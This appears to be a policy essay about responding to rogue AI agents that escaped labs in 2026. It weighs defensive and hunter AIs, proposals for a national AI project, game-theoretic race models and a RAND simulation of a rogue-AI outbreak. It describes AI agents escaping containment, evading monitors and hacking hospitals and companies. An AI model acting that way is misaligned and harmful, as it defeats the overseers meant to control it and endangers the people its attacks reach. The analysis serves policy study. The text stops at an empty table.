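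*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes the most ambitious case for defense. Protections that could stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also work against criminals, hostile states and open-weight models. Defenders were far from that level of protection in 2026, when agents got into systems through misconfigurations.

### Better access or stronger models?

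Hugging Face's problem with Claude was access, because the filters on capable models couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. A stronger model with the same filters would not have helped more. AI companies could instead check defenders' identities before an emergency and give them less restricted models. Project Glasswing already works somewhat like this, since Anthropic chose which organizations could use Mythos.

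Hugging Face recommends that defenders also keep a capable model ready to run on their own hardware. This avoids the filters on commercial models and keeps stolen credentials and attack data in-house. The company said it was not arguing against safety measures on those models, which is sensible because an attacker could also claim to be a defender.

Asking for defensive AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean asking for more capable AI. Existing models could provide many of the defensive tools that Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked for. A government could pay for hospitals to use those models, or use them to check widely used software for flaws, while limiting the training of new ones.

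The case for building more capable models would be stronger if the rogue agents kept improving, or if a hostile government supplied them with better models, because defenders who didn't improve their own models would fall behind. But if the agents ran on an older open-weight model, defenders with access to frontier models would already have a more capable one.

An escaped research model from a leading lab would be harder to stop. Defenders elsewhere might have nothing to match it, because they have only the labs' weaker public models. The lab could in principle use its own copy against the escaped ones, but it would be relying on a model it had just failed to control. Training an even stronger model would take time and might reproduce the same fault. At least in the first weeks, the defenders' larger supply of hardware and the original weights could be more useful than a stronger model. Researchers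 could study the weights to learn how the escaped copies were likely to behave.

### If the defender escapes

A hunter/killer AI would need some of the qualities that made OpenAI's agents hard to contain. It would have to be good at breaking into computers, and its operators would have to remove the safeguards that stop other models from doing so. It would also need to act faster than people could approve each step, so if it mistook a company's legitimate agents for rogue ones, it could do a lot of damage before anyone intervened.

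Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to shut them down. People facing a catastrophe might also decide to worry about the vermin later. But a self-copying program that nobody can stop would itself be an outbreak, even if a government had released it to fight a rogue AI.

Most defensive AI does not carry this much risk. GLM-5.2 analyzed logs on Hugging Face's own infrastructure and didn't need to enter anyone else's network. A model that looks for flaws in software can work on a copy of the code, with no internet connection. Existing models also already seem useful for these jobs. A government would be most tempted to build a stronger model for the hunter, which would have to work on other people's computers against an opponent trying to defeat it.

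Other AI systems could watch the hunter, but Vermeer warns that such guardrails might make it less effective, and the labs relied on AI monitors that did not prevent the escapes of 2026. A simpler precaution would be to keep the hunter on government servers and let it reach infected machines only through connections that people can cut. Those connections would be an obvious target for the rogue agents, which could stop the hunter by cutting them.

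## Could an outbreak lead to a national AI project?

The most ambitious defensive buildup would be a national AI project. Americans have proposed one since 2024, and a smaller program that uses some of the same language began in 2025. Both grew out of competition with other countries, mainly China. An outbreak would give supporters another argument for a national project, and the government a reason to take control of the data centers and laboratories it would need.

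### Four versions of the idea

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence. The proposal was listed first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Companies would build the AI under multiyear government contracts, and the defense secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders priority over others. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the report included no funding amount, and Congress hasn't created the program.

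The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18. The AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary are narrower, and include security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a rule requiring chip exporters to show that their sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity America needs.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. That period has only just begun, and the labs are still competitors.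 The Super Intelligence Force, the closest thing to a headquarters for such a project, is writing a report.

Aschenbrenner thinks some version of a national AI project is inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts his premises that AI will soon automate all cognitive jobs and that armed forces will need it, but rejects his conclusion. The objection is reasonable, because a government that badly needs a technology can also buy it from competing suppliers.

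#### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025. *Executive Order 14363* (2025) justifies the mission by citing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, leads the mission and is building a platform that combines government data with supercomputers and AI models. The aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

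About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". He has also denied reports that his office was diverting money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

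By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects and its first supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project will use AI to design and license nuclear plants, and another will simulate up to a billion power grid scenarios in a day. The mission is mostly a program for using AI in science, but the order that launched it also promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and includes national security sites among the participants (Federal Register, 2025).

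After an outbreak, Genesis would have a head start, as the planned cyber commands did in 2008. It already has a director, agreements with about 70 organizations and a funding request before Congress. Officials could add the hunt for rogue agents to its list of national challenges, which has grown from 26 to 33.

#### European defenses

European proposals start from a different fear, dependence on the United States. *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) for the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls on the European Union to monitor AI agents in real time, invest in its own AI defenses and rely less on American frontier models. This is a call for public investment, well short of a funded project to build a European frontier model.

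In the summer of 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice, this disabled both models for every customer. The cutoff can't have been permanent for the whole product line, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. But a similar decision in Washington could take away a European hospital's best defensive tool while it was fighting rogue agents.

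An outbreak would make this argument much more persuasive, in Europe and elsewhere. If several governments decided they needed their own frontier models, there would be more laboratories from which the next agents could escape. Europe could avoid some of that risk by running existing open-weight models on European hardware, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

### How large could an American project be?

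*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates what the United States could build if it tried. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of the country's economic output at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo program reached 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. The money promised to Genesis so far is about 6 percent of the $122 billion, and it is spread over more than one year.

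Berg and Ho assume that the government spends at the Apollo program's rate for three years, that 80 percent of the money buys hardware, and that chips deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. The project then uses all its chips for one 100-day training run, at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. This comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. For a second estimate, they extrapolate Nvidia's sales and assume the project takes over most of the country's AI chips, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

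A national project could carry out a training run of an estimated 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations by the end of 2027. That would be 500 times the largest training run known in July 2025, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. New gas plants could supply it if the government used emergency powers to give the project priority, according to the same analysis.

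The estimate is an upper limit that assumes political support and money. A war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for the project, could also cut off the supply of chips. And engineers have to do smaller trial runs before a very large one, a process that extra money can't speed up much.

The date is also no longer possible, because the three years of spending would have had to start in 2025. A project founded after an outbreak in 2027 would be spending into 2030. But the second method shows that American companies were already on course to buy about as many chips as an Apollo-sized budget could. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling those chips alone would give the largest AI project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. A frightened government would therefore gain the most, and the soonest, by taking over chips that companies already own.

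### What started earlier projects?

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. The government formed a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. In 1941 the British concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee ignored them for months, as Aschenbrenner recounts. The full effort began only that December, the month the United States entered the war.

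The Manhattan Project began as a race to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, the project had enough momentum to continue without its original rival. A national AI project founded to fight rogue agents might likewise continue long after the last agent was gone.

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, harmed nobody. Americans had heard that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and, by the summer of 1957, a long-range missile, but few paid much attention until the satellite passed overhead that October. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act to train more scientists and engineers. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled by 1959. President Kennedy asked for a moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put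 the first person in orbit.

These projects were responses to a rival's real or suspected progress. An accident in one of them, the Apollo program, brought real but temporary restraint. In 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad, and NASA stopped crewed flights for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the capsule. It still landed people on the moon in 1969.

COVID-19 is the best counterexample, since it led to a large technology program without a foreign rival to prompt it. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid companies billions of dollars to develop vaccines and to start manufacturing them before anyone knew whether they worked. Aschenbrenner also uses the pandemic to show how suddenly Congress can act. It approved trillions of dollars within weeks, though most of that money supported households and businesses.

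An outbreak could lead to a project like Operation Warp Speed if officials could name the product they wanted, such as an AI that finds and removes rogue agents. A race to superintelligence would be harder to justify this way, because the agents would need to be stopped long before anyone finished building a superintelligence. Supporters of a race would probably need to point to a rival, and they might have one if the agents turned out to be running on a foreign model that was better than anyone had expected.

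Aschenbrenner had predicted that the mood in Washington would change after a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that hacked critical systems by itself, or after the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American labs. The summer of 2026 was a small test of this prediction. AI agents hacked real organizations by themselves but caused little damage, and Washington responded with a voluntary pact and a task force.

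### How an outbreak could help

#### Power over computing

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make companies fill government orders before private ones. The government invoked it more than 100 times during the pandemic, according to Berg and Ho. The DX rating that the commission wanted for AI is part of this priority system.

In an outbreak, the government would have two reasons to take control of data centers. Rogue agents might be running in them, and defenders would need chips for their own AI. The first reason would disappear once engineers had cleaned the machines, but the second could last as long as people feared another outbreak. An emergency order might therefore gradually become the way a national project gets its computing power, without Congress ever voting to start the project.

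#### Control of a laboratory

If the agents came from an American lab, officials would want its model weights, its records and its staff. They might be tempted to seize the company, but doing so might be illegal. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The government is more likely to supervise the lab. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to end up like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that work closely with the Pentagon.

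The Pentagon has already used security powers against an AI developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to its systems. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

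The designation distances a company from the military, which is the opposite of what a national project would do, so the court's reasoning is more relevant to an outbreak than the designation itself. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If judges continue to accept that, a government could argue after an outbreak that it must control the most important models itself. That argument would be odd, because the developer's ability to shut its models down kept the escapes of 2026 contained.

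Courts could also obstruct a national project. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A company whose agents were attacking hospitals would have a weaker case and far less public sympathy, but it could still sue.

The export-control directive of that summer was a blunter use of power. Officials effectively switched off two frontier models for everyone, at least for a time, without a new law or a national project. This shows that security officials can impose restraint quickly, although their aim was to keep the models from foreigners, not to slow the development of better ones.

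#### The case that companies can't be trusted with their own models

Supporters of a national project already argue that private labs can't protect what they build. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project, because a start-up can't withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. His remedies include strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and military protection for data centers.

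An outbreak would be much more visible to voters than espionage, because it could close hospitals. But some protections against spies wouldn't contain an AI. Vetting staff, for example, wouldn't stop a model from escaping through a flaw in its test environment. A site with no internet connection would help against both spies and escapes, and a regulator could require one without taking over the lab.

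Governments also lose secrets. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the atomic bomb. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through hospitals and companies around the world using an attack tool that the NSA had developed and lost. The British government ran one of the AI tests that went wrong in 2026. A state project might well be more secure than a private lab, but someone would need to check its record, and secrecy would make that difficult.

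### Would a project invite sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the kind of project the commission proposed would be dangerous even if well run. They imagine the US government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the desert. China could watch the compound by satellite, and would have reason to fear it whether or not the Americans kept control of a superintelligent AI. An uncontrolled one would threaten China along with everyone else, and the Americans could use a controlled one to dominate China.

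So China would try to stop the project before it finished. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could attack the cooling systems and power plants over the internet and, as a last resort, use missiles. Burying the data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the site would be vulnerable during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists and could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

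An outbreak would strengthen the first half of their argument. If agents from an American lab had just damaged Chinese banks, Chinese leaders would readily believe that a bigger American project might also lose control of its AI. They would also doubt that a secret military model was only for defense. Each side could mistake an attack by the remaining rogue agents for sabotage by the other.

History offers less support for the idea that rivals would sabotage a national AI project by default. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But it didn't, and the Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by copying it. Rivals may behave differently if they expect superintelligence to be decisive within months, because a copy would then come too late. Nobody knows whether they will expect that, or whether they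 would notice a hidden project in time.

The three authors do not favor a pause either. They consider a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They prefer a standoff supported by inspections. An AI might carry out some of the inspections so that no human inspector learned the other side's secrets.

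#### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the related argument that a race for superintelligence becomes more dangerous as the reason for racing gets stronger. A government would race only if it believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival that is falling behind has a strong motive to attack before the race ends. The technology would also be powerful enough to make a loss of control catastrophic, and whoever controlled it at home could escape the checks of a liberal democracy.

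Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China have a problem of trust, since both would be better off holding back if each could believe that the other was doing the same. Their argument is strongest against the commission's proposal, which was openly about winning. It is weaker against a program to find software flaws or clean infected servers, because a government could want those things without believing in a decisive advantage. But such a program wouldn't need a budget like Apollo's or most of the country's chips. If a president asked for both after an outbreak, defense alone wouldn't justify the request, and Katzke and Futerman's objection would apply again.

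Aschenbrenner would reply that the race is coming anyway and that private companies would run it worse than a government would. That reply is serious if China is racing toward superintelligence and can't be persuaded to stop, but much weaker if an American project would cause China to start racing.

### Could a state project restrain AI?

Competing labs fear that any delay will help the others. A single national project would have no domestic competitor and could postpone a training run without losing customers. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would use part of its lead over rivals to work on safety, which he thinks separate companies would struggle to coordinate. The government could also forbid everyone else to train frontier models, which would be stricter than most licensing plans.

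But pooling chips also allows a much larger training run. A project committed to restraint would have to leave that capacity idle or use it for testing and defense, while the officials who funded it waited for results. The project would also need a large lead over its rivals, and fear of losing that lead is the usual argument against slowing down.

The early history of atomic energy is a warning that a government monopoly on AI could restrain civilian development while the government builds up its own AI. A 1946 law tightly restrained civilian nuclear development by giving the US government a monopoly on nuclear materials, and private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Meanwhile, the government went from a handful of bombs to more than a thousand by 1953.

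Government scientists can set strict limits for themselves. Before the first atomic test, some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that a risk above three in a million would be too high, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for the chance of losing control of an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more rather than fall behind.

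An international project would avoid some of these problems, because a rival that took part would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Some people have suggested an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, though policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project. In 1946, the United States offered a similar arrangement for atomic energy, the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were in place. After an outbreak, China could raise the same objection if the United States offered to share a project but kept its strongest models at home.

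## Would a shared scare slow a race between rivals?

Much of the case for a national AI project rests on the belief that a rival will keep building whatever happens. An outbreak that frightened both countries might weaken that belief, since neither would want to cause the next one. Economists and political scientists have studied such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Fear slows the race in some of their models and makes no difference in others, mainly because the models assume different things about what each country expects its rival to do.

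### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents the most pessimistic model. Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes nearly the whole prize. If its AI proves unsafe, the disaster harms both countries equally.

A country that deploys first pays a cost I. If the AI is safe, which has probability π, the country wins a prize worth V. If it isn't, the country suffers a disaster and loses D. If the country waits, its rival deploys, and the country gets nothing if the rival's AI is safe and loses D if it isn't. So deploying is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out. Deploying is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

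For deploying to be worthwhile at all, the prize would have to be bigger, at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If the prize lies between the two amounts, a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Only its upper limit rises with D, so the region widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race, in which waiting protects nobody. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more the country has to lose by starting one.

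Tan concludes that a warning shot would probably not slow the race. It might convince both governments that D is larger than they had thought, but deploying would still beat waiting. It could even speed the race up if each government believed that its own AI was safer, because letting the rival go first would then look more dangerous. Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers' warnings grew louder. That fits the model, but it could also have happened because officials didn't believe the warnings.

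### An illustration with numbers

In a simplified model with illustrative numbers, moving first is worth V = 10, and a disaster does D in harm to each country. The probability of disaster is q if the country deploys and p if its rival does. If the country expects its rival to deploy whenever the country waits, it should deploy when V is greater than (q − p)D.

| Choice | D = 50 | D = 500 |
|---|---|---|
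| Deploy first, q = 0.1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Deploy first, q = 0.05 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 25 = −15 |
| Wait while the rival deploys, p = 0.1 | −5 | −50 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |

When both countries' systems are equally dangerous, deploying scores 10 points higher than waiting, whether D is 50 or 500. If a country thinks its own system is half as dangerous as its rival's, the advantage of deploying grows from 12.5 points to 35 as D rises from 50 to 500. But a government whose own lab had just lost control of its agents might think its own system is the more dangerous one and put q at 0.15. It would then prefer to wait if D is 500.

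The scare does change the value of an agreement. When D is 50, a country prefers deploying first (5 points) to mutual restraint (0), but when D is 500, mutual restraint is 40 points better. Both countries would then want an enforceable agreement, but without one each would still deploy.

### Earlier models

Earlier researchers mostly assumed a race and studied how careful the competitors would be. In Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a team that cuts its safety to get ahead encourages the others to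 do the same.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so the more capable country doesn't always win. They found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide it. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the countries. Enmity measures how much a country loses if its rival wins safely. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety is one third, so it accepts a two in three chance of disaster.

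Knowing more about a rival can lead countries to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. Uncertainty can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An outbreak might likewise reveal how capable a country's models were, which could make the race more dangerous if the two sides turned out to be nearly level.

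Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that raising the average damage from a disaster makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous. The apparent conflict with Tan comes from what countries can choose in each model. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, countries choose how careful to be, so each can lower the chance of disaster on its own, while Tan's countries choose only whether to go first. The damage from a disaster affects a decision only to the extent that the decision changes the chance of the disaster. A scare could therefore make competitors test their models more thoroughly without persuading either to stop.

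### Sharing the prize

In Tan's race, the winner takes the whole prize. If the loser got a quarter of it instead, deploying first in the illustration would bring in 7.5 and waiting would bring in 2.5, so the advantage of going first would fall from 10 to 5. The harm from a disaster would still cancel out, but other considerations, such as the cost of deploying, could more easily outweigh the smaller advantage. If the countries split the prize equally, going first would have no advantage.

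Tan therefore favors treaties that commit the winner to share its gains. The loser would have to trust the winner to share them when the winner might be powerful enough to refuse. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that sometimes needs no outside enforcement, in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Competition for the prize also seems to explain much of the haste among companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race, compared with 69 under a common speed limit. Each lab races partly because it wants to win and partly because it bears only some of the risk it creates. Gan's main estimate attributes about 65 percent of the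 extra risk from racing to the wish to win.

According to Gan, the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow this race, because it requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Even if every lab devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common speed limit. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages. An outbreak could also make winning the race look more valuable, by showing what capable agents might do to an enemy's networks.

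### Making the developer pay more

Tan also assumes that a disaster harms both countries equally, but this assumption matters less than it might seem. A country that depends heavily on computers would suffer more in an outbreak than its rival, but the harm would be the same whichever country's AI caused it, so waiting still wouldn't protect the more dependent country.

The result changes if a disaster is worse for the country that causes it. In the illustration, with both probabilities at 0.1, a country would wait if it would lose over 100 points more from its own disaster than from its rival's. Rogue agents would spread across borders wherever they came from, but the country responsible might also face sanctions, retaliation or demands for compensation.

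Tan would create this difference deliberately. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying an AI, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. A disaster costs each country D, so the deposit would have to be 2D to make the developer as cautious as the two countries' joint interest requires. Nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage haste, and Tan thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people survive. The scheme would also need an authority that could collect from a superpower, and none exists. Tan accepts that a warning shot could slow the race if it was severe enough to make governments adopt such measures.

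### A rival that might stop

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the country waits. If the country isn't sure of this, then with D at 500 and both probabilities at 0.1, it should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 80 percent. With D at 50, it should deploy even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. A scare therefore reduces how much the country needs to trust its rival in order to wait, though it doesn't create that trust. If the country thinks its own system is half as dangerous, the 80 percent threshold falls to 30 percent, so confidence in its own safety work makes restraint much harder.

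*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar result. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. Suppose that winning is worth 100 points more than losing, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, a gain of 20 points. If the shared cost is below 20 points, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did, which is the classic prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is above 20 points, neither has a reason to accelerate as long as the other doesn't.

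Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same. It will suffer the shared harm either way, so that harm doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's model. Tan attributes the difference between the models to timing, since the RAND countries choose before the race begins and Tan's are already in it. But a race can still slow down after it starts. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in 2026 and then resumed, so a rival's next move is less certain than Tan assumes.

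*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. This is a serious objection to answering an outbreak with a crash program, which would also deepen the problem of trust that Katzke and Futerman describe.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how much harm governments would have to expect from losing control of AI before they would pause. In its model, a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses to maximize safety has none but is less likely to win. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and luck plays a small part, a mutual pause becomes stable when losing control would harm each country about 1.6 times as much as winning would benefit it. A country would pause while its rival raced only if the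 harm were about 8.9 times the benefit. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously might put the harm far higher, but an outbreak that people survived would be weaker evidence for such a figure.

#### When rivals can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can observe each other's progress and change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both companies' profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they might race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable. A leader then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival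 never does, because the danger comes only from the most advanced AI and the rival needs time to catch up.

This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that a scare could slow a race, but it depends on rivals seeing what each other is doing. If companies can hide new models for a while before releasing them, a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. That is discouraging, because the leading labs already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Racing also remains a stable outcome at every level of danger.

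Better monitoring doesn't always stop a race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire at first, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

### Keeping a pause in place

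Even if both countries agreed to a pause, it might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leader and a follower that is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a follower that started cheating after two years would need less than six months, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond.

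In Gan's example, the pause is worth keeping for both countries for almost 19 months. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of inspection extends the limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the reasoning suggests that a scare could help by making governments value a pause more and pay for more inspection, provided they set it up before the fear faded.

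### Voters and companies

Most of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker, but presidents have to win elections. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that short-term political interests may conflict with a country's long-term interest. Voters could restrain a government even when the shared harm of a disaster can't. If a government would lose 15 points to public anger by deploying a powerful model soon after an outbreak, a prize of 10 would no longer make deploying worthwhile, even if its rival was about to deploy. Public anger would work like Tan's deposit, because only the government that deployed would lose by it. But voters might also punish a president who let a rival win.

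Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. But in their model, a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. Abraham and colleagues' model doesn't include public backlash, but they suggest that small accidents could cause a backlash that stalls development, so that accelerating would no longer give a country much of an advantage.

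Private companies also make many of the decisions that the models assign to countries. In Gan's model of companies, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds them all. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies without waiting for a rival country to act, but those companies would still worry about foreign labs.

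Roussel and colleagues are fairly hopeful that fear is already changing policy. They cite polls, expert warnings and President Biden's 2023 executive order as signs that governments are taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. Trump has since revoked that order, although the public is still worried.

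## What do officials choose in simulated AI crises?

In crisis exercises, people who have worked in government or who study it recommend responses to a fictional emergency, whereas models of technology races start from assumptions about what governments want. In a 2025 RAND exercise about a rogue AI outbreak, the players wanted to trace the attack, shut down vulnerable machines and strengthen cyber defenses. RAND's account doesn't record anyone proposing to slow the development of AI.

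### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND held over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each session had different players, who acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

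The game begins after a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack. A week later in the game, they learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, so their goals are unknown.

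Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organizations. One session had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The results therefore partly reflect what policy analysts think officials should do.

### Confront China or work with it?

The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

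The players thought the United States would have to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it. It could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan while asking the Chinese government for close help with its networks. The players learned the truth after a week, but by then a president who had wrongly accused China on the second day might have lost it as a partner. In a real crisis, learning the truth may take longer than a week. OpenAI took five days to come forward about the Hugging Face attack, even though the agents were on its own servers.

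All four groups said that fighting a rogue AI would require international cooperation, including with China, and that a back channel for this should exist before a crisis. Treating China as a partner is one sign of restraint, but the players wanted cooperation in order to contain the agents. Two governments can do that, for example by sharing data on infected servers, while both keep training stronger models.

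Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They settled on strengthening cyber defenses around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also worried about further attacks, and the less they knew about what might come next, the more they favored aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

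### What the players asked for

Many players thought that existing capabilities were inadequate to respond to such an attack, and that a rogue AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible to stop. They wanted the government to prepare in advance.

| Request | Purpose | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
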